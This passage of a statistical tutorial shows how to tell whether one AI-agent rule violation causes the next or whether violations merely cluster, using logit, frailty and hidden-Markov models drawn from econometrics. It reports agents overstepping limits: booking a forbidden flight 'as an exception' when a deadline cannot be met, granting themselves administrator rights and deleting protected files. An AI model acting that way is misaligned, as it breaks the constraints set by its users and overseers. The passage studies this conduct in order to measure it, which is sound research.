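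For runs of other lengths and totals, the analyst can shuffle the steps within each run thousands of times and compare the number of adjacent violations in the real logs with the numbers in the shuffled ones. Runs with no violations or only violations don't affect the comparison, because shuffling doesn't change them.

### Estimate the effect from matched sequences

A logit model can measure how much a violation changes the risk of another at the next step, which the shuffle test doesn't do. The model works with odds, the probability of violating divided by the probability of complying. Let a run's odds of a violation be exp(α) after a compliant step and exp(α + γ) after a violation. The value of α differs between runs but stays constant within each one, and the lag effect, γ, is the same for all runs.

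Compare the sequences 0011 and 0101. Both start with compliance, so the probability of step one is the same. The remaining steps have these probabilities:

| Step | Run with 0011 | Run with 0101 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 / (1 + exp(α)) | exp(α) / (1 + exp(α)) |
| 3 | exp(α) / (1 + exp(α)) | 1 / (1 + exp(α + γ)) |
| 4 | exp(α + γ) / (1 + exp(α + γ)) | exp(α) / (1 + exp(α)) |

Multiplying down each column gives the same denominator for both sequences. The numerators are exp(2α + γ) for 0011 and exp(2α) for 0101, so 0011 is exp(γ) times as likely. The run's own proneness, α, cancels out, so the same ratio holds for every run and therefore for the total number of runs with each sequence. Econometricians call this approach a fixed-effects logit.

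If 90 runs show 0011 and 30 show 0101, the estimate of γ is ln(90/30) = 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 1.51. At that estimate, a violation triples the odds of another at the next step, which raises a 6% risk to 16% and a 30% risk to 56%.

The sequences 1100 and 1010 give a second estimate of exp(γ) in the same way. Most other pairs can't be used to estimate it. For example, α doesn't cancel in the ratio of 0011 to 0110, because 0011 ends with a violation and 0110 ends with compliance.

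This comparison can distinguish the two sets of 1,000 runs that looked the same after two steps. With 200 bad starters and 800 good starters, an average of nine runs show 0011 and nine show 0101, so the ratio is correctly 1. If the 24% risk after a violation and the 6% risk after compliance also apply at later steps in the 1,000 identical runs, about 12.5 runs show 0011 and 2.5 show 0101. That ratio is 4.9, which matches the true ratio of the odds at 24% to the odds at 6%. But fewer than 20 of the 1,000 runs in each set are useful, so a precise estimate would require many thousands of runs.

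### False negatives and false positives

The comparison can miss a large effect or find one where none exists. The table adds three cases to those two sets of runs.

| How the runs work | Ratio of 0011 to 0101 | Risk after forced compliance → forced violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bad and good starters | 1.0 | No change |
| Identical runs, only the last step matters | 4.9 | 6% → 24% |
| Pólya urn, balls added after either colour | 1.0 | 6.7% → 40% |
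| Heckman's urn, balls added only after red | 1.5 | 10% → 40% |
| An obstacle appears or clears after step two | 9.5 | No change |

The comparison gives a false negative for the Pólya urn. A violation raises the risk at the next step from 6.7% to 40%, but the sequences 0011 and 0101 are equally likely because they have equal totals, so the estimate of γ is zero. The comparison works best when a violation mainly affects the next step, because violations then come close together. In the urn, a violation at step one raises the risk at step four as much as at step two.

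In Heckman's urn, a forced violation multiplies the odds of another by 6, but the comparison gives an estimate of only 1.5. An agent that gives itself administrator rights may resemble this urn, because it keeps those rights through later compliant steps. An estimated effect near zero is therefore not proof that violations have no lasting effect.

Changing conditions cause the false positive. Suppose an obstacle raises the risk of a violation from 5% to 50%. In half of the runs the obstacle appears after step two, and in the other half it is there from the start and clears after step two. Violations have no effect on later steps, yet the sequence 0011 occurs in 11.3% of runs and 0101 in 1.2%, which gives an estimated γ of 2.25. Comparing 1100 with 1010 gives the same estimate, so agreement between the two does not rule out a false positive.

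The two estimates disagree if the obstacle appears after step two in every run. The ratio of 0011 to 0101 is then 19, and the ratio of 1100 to 1010 is 1/19. Such a reversal suggests a change that affects all runs at the same step, such as the rising return target in Ling and colleagues' portfolio experiment. Changes that come at different steps in different runs are harder to spot. If the log records them, an analyst can restrict the comparison to runs where conditions stayed the same from step two to step four.

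Unrecorded changes are a serious concern because a faulty tool or a confusing instruction can appear at any point in a run. Heckman found evidence of such changes in married women's employment. The unmeasured causes of employment became less correlated as the time between two decisions grew, which is inconsistent with a constant α for each person. Heckman warned that modeling these causes incorrectly distorts the estimated effect of past employment.

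### Short runs push the estimate down

Another way to remove run differences is to calculate a repeat gap within each run and average the results. This compares each run only with itself, but the average is too low in short runs.

Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, exposed the problem in research on whether basketball players make shots in streaks. The problem appears even in three flips of a fair coin. In six of the eight possible sequences, at least one flip follows a head, because there is a head in the first two flips.

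| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of them that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |

The six sequences are equally likely, and the average share of heads among flips that follow a head is 5/12, or 42%, even though the flips are independent. Each sequence counts equally in this average, so HHH, with two heads after heads, gets no more weight than HTT, with a single tail after a head. If we instead pool the eight flips that follow a head, four are heads, and we get the correct 50%.

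The repeat gap is even more biased. Only four of the sequences have one flip that follows a head and one that follows a tail: HTT, HTH, THT and THH. Their gaps are 0, −1, −1 and 0, which average −50 percentage points. A player with no tendency to streak would appear strongly streak-averse by this measure, so a player whose measured gap is zero may be streaky.

Pooling removes this bias for identical coins, but when runs differ in baseline risk, the pooled estimate mixes that difference with the effect of past violations. Heckman's remedy was to give each person a separate intercept in a regression of the present outcome on past ones. For agents, this means estimating a baseline risk for each run, but that estimate uses the same few steps as the estimate of the effect. Once a run's average is fixed, a violation at one step means fewer violations among the others, so violations appear to prevent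 each other.

Economists call the resulting error *Nickell bias*. It is approximately

−(1 + γ) / (T − 1),

where T is the number of consecutive pairs of steps in each run. Here γ is the lag effect in a linear model, so it is a change in probability and not in the logarithm of the odds. When γ is zero and each run's risk is constant, the exact bias is −1/T. The approximation is a little too large in very short runs.

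With eight steps per run, the earlier example of 200 bad starters and 800 good starters has seven pairs per run. The true effect is zero, but the pooled repeat gap is still 18 percentage points, and an analyst who gives each run its own intercept estimates an effect of about −14 points.

The shuffle test also helps with short-run bias. Shuffled runs have the same totals and the same bias as the real runs, so an analyst can compare the real estimate with the average shuffled estimate. Comparing 0011 with 0101 avoids the bias because it doesn't estimate a separate baseline for each run.

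### Off-path tool calls in Toolathlon

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) applied the own-intercept method to agent logs from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office, coding and data tasks three times. The tasks involve software such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes and take about 20 turns on average. The study concerns tool choices, not rule violations. An agent may be free to use an unusual tool, and many runs that do so succeed.

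For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A call to any other tool counted as "off-canonical". Lee analyzed only cases where a model succeeded in some of its three attempts at a task and failed in others.

Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls, an off-path call raised the probability that the next call was off-path by 22.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 25.2). The baseline rate was 18.1%. The rise was 24.7 points in runs that failed and 20.7 points in runs that succeeded. Lee concludes that departures from the usual path reinforce themselves and build up until the run fails.

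The regression gave each run its own intercept, so the result can't arise merely because some runs used unusual tools throughout. Nickell bias can't explain it either, because that bias is negative. The sample contains about 1,476 runs, with roughly 24 pairs per run. By the formula above, the estimate is about 5 or 6 points too low, and a corrected figure would be about 28 points. The logs therefore give good evidence that off-path calls come close together within runs, but weaker evidence that one such call causes another.

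**Bursts of related calls** could produce the whole rise. One decision to use an unusual tool can produce several off-path calls, just as one decision to run the forbidden script produces five commands. In the paper's example, the agent had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A successful run took six steps. A failed run began with the same five calls, then switched to a different tool for fetching web pages and made 32 further off-path calls without writing the required file. Those off-path calls may all follow from one decision or one misunderstanding.

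The bursts could be short. Suppose each decision has an independent 18.1% chance of being off-path, and an off-path decision takes an average of 1.4 calls to carry out. The probability of an off-path call is then 18% after an on-path call and 41% after an off-path one, which is the rise that Lee found. Retries alone might account for many of the extra calls, since agents repeated the same failed tool in about 47% of error events, and a retry of an off-path call is also off-path.

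Conditions that change during a run could also explain clustered violations. A missing file or a broken login could make several unusual tools useful in succession. A separate intercept for each run doesn't control for a cause that comes and goes within the run. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, write of task errors that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". If so, the confusion could cause each error without any error causing the next, though they do not test this.

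Lee argues for causation on the grounds that the runs differ only through random sampling of the model's text. Sampling makes the three runs comparable at the start, but by the time an agent makes a particular off-path call, its transcript differs from those of the other runs. Something in that transcript may have prompted both that call and the next one. To use the sampling as a natural experiment on one call, an analyst would have to compare continuations from the same transcript.

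Lee's check on the timing of the first off-path call compares runs that left the path early with runs that left it later. The check fails because the two groups were not comparable before that call. The early group already had a lower adherence score, which compares the tools a run has used so far with the usual set. Lee takes the difference as a sign that these runs were already drifting. It may also arise partly because a run that leaves early has had less time to use the expected tools.

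The same analysis found no relationship between how early a run first left the path and whether it succeeded. Lee reads this as evidence against a single early mistake deciding the outcome. It is also hard to reconcile with strong self-reinforcement, which should do more damage the earlier it starts. If each call directly affects only the next one, the 22.7-point effect shrinks to about 5 points after two calls and 1 point after three. One off-path call would then lead to about 0.3 further ones on average, too few for a single departure to grow steadily until the run fails.

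The larger effect in failed runs isn't strong evidence of self-reinforcement either. Long bursts may use up the available steps and make failure more likely. Sorting runs by outcome would then put more of those bursts in the failed group, even if no off-path decision led to another.

Lee could run two more analyses on the same logs. The first would count consecutive calls to the same tool as one episode and estimate the effect between episodes. If the rise mostly disappeared, bursts would be the likely explanation. The second would look at calls that follow an on-path call and test whether the call before the on-path one still matters. If only the latest call affects the next one, that earlier call should make no difference, apart from the short-run bias. A remaining association would suggest changing conditions or an effect that lasts longer than one call.

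Lee acknowledges that an unobserved feature of a run could cause both closer adherence to the usual path and success. This also limits the paper's estimate of the benefit from a monitor that restarts the third of runs with the lowest adherence three quarters of the way through. Lee estimated that the monitor could raise success in those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, but assumed that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful ones and did not test any restarts.

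Lee proposes copying a run at that point, leaving one copy alone, and either returning the other to the usual path or nudging it towards the usual tools. This would test whether the correction improves success, but not how one off-path call affects the next, because the correction would change much more than a single call.

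## Fit models with run differences and past violations

Comparing sequences such as 0011 and 0101 requires no assumption about how proneness varies between runs, but in the earlier example it used fewer than 20 of the 1,000 runs. A model of the whole sequence uses every run, but the analyst must specify how runs differ, how long a violation's influence lasts and how conditions change. A mistake about one of these distorts the estimates of the others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists several families of model for dependent outcomes and concludes that none suits every case. It is therefore best to start with a simple model and add one cause of bunching at a time.

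### Groups of runs with fixed risks

A latent-class mixture assumes that runs come from a few groups, or classes, that the log doesn't record. Every run in class c has the same probability of a violation, p_c, at every step. If a share π_c of runs belongs to class c, a particular sequence of T steps with k violations has probability

Σ π_c × p_cᵏ × (1 − p_c)ᵀ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over the classes. The earlier example has two classes, with shares of 0.2 and 0.8 and risks of 0.30 and 0.02.

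Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a run is a bad starter. This probability is 79% after a violation at step one and falls to 26% if the next seven steps are compliant. For a run with two violations in eight steps, it is 88%.

Because the order of the steps doesn't matter in this model, runs of length T give only T independent frequencies. A model with C classes has 2C − 1 unknowns, so estimating two classes takes at least three steps per run, and estimating three takes at least five.

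The mixture is a useful baseline, but the classes it produces aren't evidence that the runs really differ. If an analyst fitted it to two steps of the 1,000 identical runs, in which a violation did raise the risk at the next step, it would still produce a high-risk and a low-risk class, because it has no other way to account for the repeat gap. An analyst can check the classes by reading the transcripts of runs assigned to the high-risk class, stopping before the first violation. If nothing distinguishes these runs before that point, the classes may be an artifact.

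### A random intercept and a lagged violation

The next model allows both explanations. Let yᵢₜ be 1 if run i violates at step t and 0 if it complies. The log-odds of a violation are

ln[P(yᵢₜ = 1) / P(yᵢₜ = 0)] = μ + αᵢ + γyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βxᵢₜ,

where αᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

- μ sets the risk for a typical run after a compliant step.
- αᵢ is the run's lasting departure from that risk. If σ is 1.5, a run one standard deviation above average has 4.5 times the typical odds of violating.
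- γ is the lag effect, with the same meaning as in the fixed-effects logit.
- β measures the influence of recorded conditions, xᵢₜ, such as the number of steps left.

Logistic noise has a variance of 3.29, so lasting differences between runs account for σ²/(σ² + 3.29) of the unexplained variation, or 41% when σ is 1.5.

Estimating a separate intercept for every run pushed γ down in short runs. This model largely avoids that bias by estimating only the spread of the intercepts. But it assumes that the intercepts αᵢ are normally distributed and unrelated to xᵢₜ. The second assumption fails if difficult tasks both contain more obstacles and make the agent riskier in other ways. Adding each run's average of xᵢₜ to the equation removes much of this problem. When the log contains several runs of each task, the analyst should also give each task its own random intercept.

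### Frailty and a count of past violations

The lag effect disappears after one compliant step. For an effect that lasts, such as that of an agent granting itself administrator rights, a recurrent-event model is more suitable. It describes the hazard of run i at time t as

hᵢ(t) = uᵢ × h₀(t) × exp(δNᵢ(t) + βxᵢ(t)).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which all runs share, and Nᵢ(t) is the number of violations so far. Each violation multiplies all later hazards by exp(δ), so δ is the counterpart of γ for lasting effects. The frailty uᵢ is the run's own multiplier. It has a mean of 1 by convention, and analysts often assume it follows a gamma distribution with variance θ.

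Frailty can make past violations highly predictive even when they cause nothing. To see this, set δ and β to zero. Before the run starts, the probability density of u is proportional to

u^(1/θ − 1) × exp(−u/θ).

Suppose the run then has n violations during a period in which the baseline hazard adds up to H. The likelihood of that record is proportional to

uⁿ × exp(−uH).

Multiplying the two gives

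u^(1/θ + n − 1) × exp(−u(1/θ + H)),

which is another gamma distribution, with shape 1/θ + n and rate 1/θ + H. The mean of a gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so the expected multiplier is

(1/θ + n) / (1/θ + H) = (1 + θn) / (1 + θH).

Two runs at the same point have the same H. If one has had a single violation and the other none, the first run's predicted risk is 1 + θ times the second's. The first run's frailty has not changed since the start, only the analyst's estimate of it.

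The table shows the result for θ = 2 after eight opportunities with a baseline hazard of 5% each, so H = 0.4. The formula is exact in continuous time and a good approximation when the risk per step is small.

| Violations so far | Expected multiplier | Predicted hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1.67 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.78 | 13.9% |
| 3 | 3.89 | 19.4% |

A run with one violation returns to a multiplier of 1 when H reaches 1, here after 20 opportunities in total, because it has then had exactly as many violations as the baseline predicts.

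The denominator, 1 + θH, is the same for every run at a given time, so a model without frailty can fit the same data if its baseline hazard can take any shape and each violation adds a fixed amount to the hazard. This is the continuous-time version of the match between Pólya's urn and a mixture. The model above can separate δ from θ only because each violation multiplies the risk by exp(δ), while under gamma frailty each violation raises the predicted risk by the same amount.

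### What rests on the frailty distribution

That distinction depends on the frailty being gamma-distributed. The 200 bad starters have a frailty of 3.95 and the 800 good starters have a frailty of 0.26, which gives a variance of 2.17. The next table compares this two-group distribution with two smooth distributions that have the same mean and variance. It lists the expected multiplier early in a run, when H is close to zero. In every row, violations have no effect on later violations.

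| Frailty distribution | No violations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Gamma | 1 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Log-normal | 1 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 31.9 |

All three distributions give the same multiplier for the first violation but different multipliers for the next two. In the two-group case, the multiplier stops rising once the run is almost certainly a bad starter. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of extremely risky runs, so each further violation points to a still higher frailty.

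The true δ is zero in both of the other rows, but an analyst who assumes gamma frailty would misread them. The log-normal row fits perfectly with θ = 0 and exp(δ) = 3.2, which would mean that runs don't differ and each violation triples the risk. The two-group row fits best with θ = 3.6 and exp(δ) = 0.69, which would mean that each violation makes the agent 31% less likely to violate again.

These errors shrink when runs are long enough to contain many violations, because each run then provides enough data to estimate its own risk and the assumed distribution matters less. Most agent runs have few violations, so the analyst should fit at least one model with a smooth distribution of risk and one with discrete classes, and distrust any effect that appears in only one of them.

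### Conditions that change during a run

A latent Markov model, also called a hidden Markov model, replaces the fixed frailty with an unrecorded state that can change at every step. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, apply one to sessions in which Claude and OpenAI models answer a series of benchmark tasks without a reset. Their outcomes are correct and incorrect answers, not rule violations. In its simplest form, the model has two parts:

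P(zₜ₊₁ = s′ | zₜ = s) = Aₛₛ′ and P(yₜ = 1 | zₜ = s) = pₛ.

The state zₜ might correspond to a clear path or a blocked one. The matrix A contains the probabilities of moving between states, and pₛ is the probability of the outcome in state s. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also let pₛ vary with the type of task. They choose the number of states by testing how well models with different numbers predict held-out data, and warn that the states have no predefined meaning. Their results suggest that treating the answers as independent may make reliability estimates overconfident.

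Suppose the violation risk is 2% per step when the agent's path is clear and 40% when it is blocked. A clear path becomes blocked with probability 0.05 per step, and a blocked path clears with probability 0.20. In the long run the agent is blocked a fifth of the time, and a violation is about 20 percentage points more likely right after another violation than after a step without one, even though violations have no effect on later risk.

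Fixed differences between runs or a lag effect could produce the same initial gap in violation rates, but the gaps differ at later steps. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the violation rate a given number of steps after a violation and the rate the same number of steps after a compliant step.

| Cause of the gap | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
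| Fixed run differences | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Hidden state that changes | 20 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Effect on the next step only | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Heckman's data on married women resemble the middle row. The unmeasured causes of employment had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years. A Markov process predicts a two-year correlation of about 0.84, the square of the one-year figure.

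When an obstacle appears once and never clears, a change-point model may fit better. It assumes constant behavior between abrupt breaks. A latent Markov model can also represent such an obstacle, using a state that the agent can't leave.

A latent Markov model can also hide a true effect. Suppose a violation produces an error message that leaves the agent confused for ten steps. The confusion is an unrecorded state, so it would appear in the model as a changing condition, although the violation caused it. Heckman acknowledges the same weakness in the employment analysis, which assumes without a test that unmeasured causes affect choices but are not affected by them. If that is false, an apparent drift in background causes may be true state dependence. An analyst can relax the assumption by letting the transition probabilities depend on whether the agent has just violated. But this adds parameters,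 and short runs may not provide enough data to distinguish them.

### Logs that miss the beginning

A model with a lagged violation needs a value for the step before the first step it predicts. If the log starts mid-run, that value already depends on the run's proneness to violations. Economists call this the initial conditions problem.

The bad and good starters show how treating the first record as unrelated to αᵢ inflates γ. Suppose the first recorded step is an ordinary step in the middle of each run. Bad starters are then far more common among runs that violate at that step than among runs that comply, but the model implies the same mix in both groups. It can therefore fit the repeat gap at the next step only with a large γ, although the true value is zero.

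Heckman's solution is to give the first recorded outcome, yᵢ₀, its own equation:

ln[P(yᵢ₀ = 1) / P(yᵢ₀ = 0)] = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₀ + καᵢ.

The same αᵢ appears here and in the equation for later steps, and κ measures how strongly it influenced the first record. Wooldridge works in the other direction and predicts the run's proneness from that record:

αᵢ = a₀ + a₁yᵢ₀ + a₂x̄ᵢ + ηᵢ.

Here x̄ᵢ is the run's average of the recorded conditions and ηᵢ is a normally distributed remainder. Wooldridge's version is easier to fit because the analyst only has to add yᵢ₀ and x̄ᵢ to an ordinary random-intercept model. Each solution depends on its extra equation being right.

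The initial values problem is mild when the log starts at step one and the agent has no memory of earlier sessions. No violation can precede step one, so the first lag is zero for every run. *The Wooldridge Method for the Initial Values Problem Is Simple* (Akay, 2009) compares Wooldridge's method with the ideal case, in which starting values are known constants. Few economic surveys come close to this, because people have usually worked or shopped for years before the first interview.

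Agent logs lose this advantage if the operator keeps only the last 50 steps, or if recording starts when a monitor first raises an alarm. They also lose it when notes or memory carry over from one session to the next, as in the ten consecutive Wordle games described earlier. In that case, the best fix is to join the sessions into one long history.

Collecting more steps may not remove the bias from an unknown starting state. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2020) studied repeat purchases of grocery brands and found that common shortcuts for handling the first purchase can bias the estimated state dependence by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in relatively long records. Its method estimates each shopper's starting state with the rest of the model, and assumes that prices and purchases have settled into a stable pattern. That assumption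 is plausible for established grocery products but not for an agent, because its transcript grows and its remaining steps run out.

### How far the estimates moved in economics

Heckman estimated how much each earlier year of work in the sample affected a woman's employment. He used a probit model, which is like a logit but assumes normally distributed noise. Among women aged 45 to 59, the estimated effect was 1.46 when he ignored lasting differences between women and 0.136 when he allowed for general correlation between the unmeasured causes. An effect of 1.46 would raise a 50% chance of working to 93%, while 0.136 would raise it to 55%. Among women aged 30 to 44, the estimate fell from 1.14 to 0.116, and Heckman found no good evidence of any effect.

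The estimates also depended on how the unmeasured causes were modeled. Requiring those causes to follow a Markov process doubled the estimate for the older women to 0.273. Heckman tentatively preferred this version. The evidence that the effect was above zero was moderate, and it was weaker when the variance of the unmeasured causes could change from year to year.

In *True Versus Spurious State Dependence in Firm Performance*, Kaiser and Kongsted (2004) asked whether exporting makes a West German manufacturer more likely to export later. Almost all exporters (98%) were still exporting at the next observation. They fitted three logit models to the same 459 firms.

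| Treatment of firm differences | γ (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | Share of unexplained variation due to lasting differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random intercept, Heckman's solution | 1.80 (0.37) | 6 | Above 90% |
| Random intercept, Wooldridge's solution | 2.77 (0.40) | 16 | About 40% |
| Fixed effects | 2.53 (1.69) | 13 | Not estimated |

Both random-intercept models show a clear effect of past exports, which supports the main conclusion that some of the persistence is true state dependence. But the two models give very different estimates of the size of that effect and of how much firms vary.

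Kaiser and Kongsted compared two random-intercept models against the fixed-effects model, because it makes no assumption about the first record. They favored Wooldridge's solution, whose estimate is closer to the fixed-effects estimate of 2.53. But the fixed-effects model could use only 114 sequences, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 5.8. Formal tests rejected neither random-intercept model. The fixed-effects estimate was too imprecise to show which one was better, and the same will often be true for agents with short runs and few violations.

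Shopping records allow a more demanding test because they contain many choices per household. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) examined why shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time. They let preferences vary between households without assuming one convenient distribution, and the effect of past purchases remained. They also ruled out taste shocks that persist from one purchase to the next, the shopping equivalent of changing conditions. They then compared possible mechanisms, such as loyalty and the cost of searching for alternatives. With Simonov, they later published the warning about first purchases, which means that the estimated size of an effect may be wrong even if the effect survives these checks.

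### Obstacles belong in the model

For agents, the most important changing condition may be discovering that the task is impossible without breaking a rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) created such conflicts in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical scenario. In one case, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00 without air travel. It searched every rail route and found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After several retries, the system confirmed that no permitted option could meet the deadline. The agent then wrote that it had exhausted the trains and would book a flight "as an exception".

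Jiang and Tang report that agents rarely start out intending to commit a violation and usually form the intention as evidence of infeasibility accumulates. When they removed the urgency from the same deadlock, the agent refused and explained that no compliant route was available. Their account of when the intention forms comes from a qualitative reading of transcripts, and they did not estimate how the hazard changed from step to step.

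Jiang and Tang's measurements across runs show that pressure matters, but not when it matters. The average share of constraints that GPT-4o satisfied at each step fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 69% to 47%. Shielding the planning part of the agent from signs of friction and urgency raised Gemini's high-pressure average to 56%, but GPT-4o's rose by less than two points. Jiang and Tang take this as confirmation that the perception of pressure causes the violations, which is a strong conclusion given how little GPT-4o changed.

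If agents do behave like the one in the Tokyo case, their early steps will all be compliant and their violations will all come after the deadlock. A random intercept can't represent this, because it raises or lowers the risk of the whole run. In the earlier example with clear and blocked paths, a logit with only a lagged violation gives γ = 1.5. Adding a random intercept hardly changes that figure in very long runs, since every run is blocked for about the same share of the time. If the log records whether the path is blocked, adding that variable to the model reduces γ to zero, because the violation rate is 40% in blocked steps and 2% in clear ones, whatever the agent did at the step before.

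The variable must be able to change during the run. A fixed label such as "impossible task" can't explain why the violations start at step twelve. *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) describes pressure as the work still needed divided by the capacity that remains, multiplied by a factor for the user's urgency. The paper presents the formula as a concept, not a calculation, but each part has a measurable counterpart: failed tool calls, steps left and urgent messages. Because urgency multiplies the other terms, the analyst should include its interaction with the obstacle. The refusal in the calm version of the Tokyo task also suggests that a deadlock and urgency together have an effect that the deadlock alone does not.

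Some obstacles are consequences of violations, as when an agent deletes a protected file and later can't finish without it. The analyst should not adjust for these obstacles or for beliefs that a violation produced, so the log should separate obstacles that the environment imposed from those that the agent created. Violations also affect the count of failed compliant attempts, because an agent that has booked the flight stops looking for trains and its count stops rising. It is safer to record when the environment ruled out the last compliant option and when the agent first saw evidence of this.

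### Fit rival models and report how the effect moves

Before fitting the candidate models to real logs, the analyst should check that they can recover a known effect from simulated runs. These runs should have the same number of tasks, run lengths and overall violation rate as the real ones, with γ set to zero in some simulations and to a value large enough to matter, such as 1.1, in others. She then fits every model and counts how often it produces a false positive when γ is zero, and how often its confidence interval contains the true γ.

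The simulated data should also violate the models' assumptions. A random-intercept model will usually perform well on runs with normally distributed intercepts. Tests are more informative when the intercepts come from two distinct groups or a long-tailed distribution, an obstacle appears midway through a run, logs start late, or labels contain realistic errors. If a model estimates an effect of past violations in most simulations with a hidden obstacle and γ = 0, a similar estimate from the real logs is weak evidence of a true effect.

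The next step is to fit the models to most of the real data and compare their predictions for the rest. The analyst should hold out whole tasks, because runs of the same task share causes, and fitting a model to some of them could improve its predictions for the others. The usual score is the sum of the log probabilities a model assigns to the held-out sequences. Heckman made a similar comparison by predicting employment in 1971–73 from models fitted to the three previous years. A model that included past work but no lasting differences between people predicted those years worse than a model that included neither.

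The table shows the expected result for the 200 bad starters and 800 good starters, with a large training set and 1,000 held-out runs of three steps each.

| Model | Estimated γ | Held-out score relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Same constant risk for every run | 0 by assumption | −31 |
| Lagged violation only | 1.56 | −9 |
| Two classes | 0 by assumption | 0 |
| Two classes and a lagged violation | 0 | 0 |

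A difference of 9 means the two-class model assigned the held-out data a probability several thousand times higher. Much of the advantage comes from runs in which a violation is followed by a compliant step and then another violation. About 13 of the 1,000 runs follow this pattern, while the model with only a lagged violation predicts about 4.

The analyst can estimate a margin of error for γ by resampling whole tasks with replacement and refitting the models each time. Treating every step as an independent observation would make the margin too small, because dependent outcomes carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

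The analyst should publish the full table of estimates and scores, including those for rejected models. If γ falls from 1.6 to 0.2 when obstacles enter the model, readers need both numbers. If several models predict equally well and their estimates run from 0 to 1.2, the analyst should report the whole range as the finding, because choosing the model with the narrowest confidence interval would hide it.

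## Repeat runs and randomise how they start

When models fit the same logs equally well but give different estimates of the lag effect, more modeling may not show which estimate is right. An experimenter can collect better data by running each task many times and choosing the agent's starting instructions.

### Selection makes a pooled hazard fall

The *pooled hazard* at a step is the share of runs with no earlier violation that commit one at that step. It falls over time whenever runs have different but constant risks, as in the Beta(0.2, 1.8) mixture described earlier. The table shows average counts for 1,000 runs from that mixture.

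| Step | Runs without a violation so far | First violations | Pooled hazard | Average risk of the runs that violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 30% |
| 3 | 840 | 42 | 5% | 24% |
| 4 | 798 | 32 | 4% | 20% |

As with the bad and good starters, the riskiest runs tend to leave the pool first, although no run has changed. If the runs in the pool have an average risk of m, and the variance of their risks is v, the pooled hazard at the next step is

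m − v / (1 − m).

At step one, m is 0.10 and v is 0.03, which gives 0.067 for step two.

Constant risks can't make the pooled hazard rise, because a variance can't be negative. If the hazard rises, the risk must have risen in at least some runs, unless safe runs are leaving the pool because they finish their tasks early. A fall is much less informative, because this mixture has the same falling hazard as the Pólya urn that produces the same logs, and in the urn each compliant step does lower the run's risk.

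Selection can also hide a rise in risk. Suppose that in the earlier example, risk grows by a tenth at each step for both bad and good starters. By step five, each run is 46% riskier than at the start, but the pooled hazard has fallen from 7.6% to 4.9%.

### Hazards in a waiting game

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) measured hazards in 84,540 runs of a game based on the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting. An agent that waited until the end received two. The rules allowed agents to take the marshmallow, so it wasn't a violation. Because taking it ended the run, the game also can't show whether one lapse leads to another.

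Across the eight models, agents took the marshmallow at the first step in 6.2% of runs. They took it at some point in only 17.6%, which implies an average hazard of about 0.7% per step over the other 19 steps. Selection could account for much of this drop. Bogdanov and colleagues gave the agents different personas, and the odds of taking the marshmallow at any step were 8.7 times as high for a "child" as for an "adult". They were about four times as high for agents told they craved marshmallows as for agents told nothing about their tastes. When these personas are pooled, the more impulsive agents tend to take the marshmallow early, which lowers the average hazard among those that remain.

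The agents' stated reasons also changed, with impulse or craving falling from 43% of reasons early in the game to 16% late in the game. This too may be partly due to selection, since "children" cited impulse more often than other personas and were more likely to drop out early.

The shape of the hazard differed between models. It was nearly flat for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, though GPT-4o-mini took the marshmallow so rarely (the study classified 15 cases) that its curve was almost bound to look flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, which could come from selection, a real decline in risk, or both. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the game. Constant risks can't produce a second peak, so some of those runs must have become riskier as the game went on. An earlier lapse can't have caused this, because a lapse ended the run. The agents could see the step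 number, so the passage of time itself may have changed their behavior.

### Ord's half-life and its revision

Researchers have debated the same question for task failure, using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

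In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's more complex curve. An agent would then have a half-life, so if it succeeded at half of one-hour tasks, it would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

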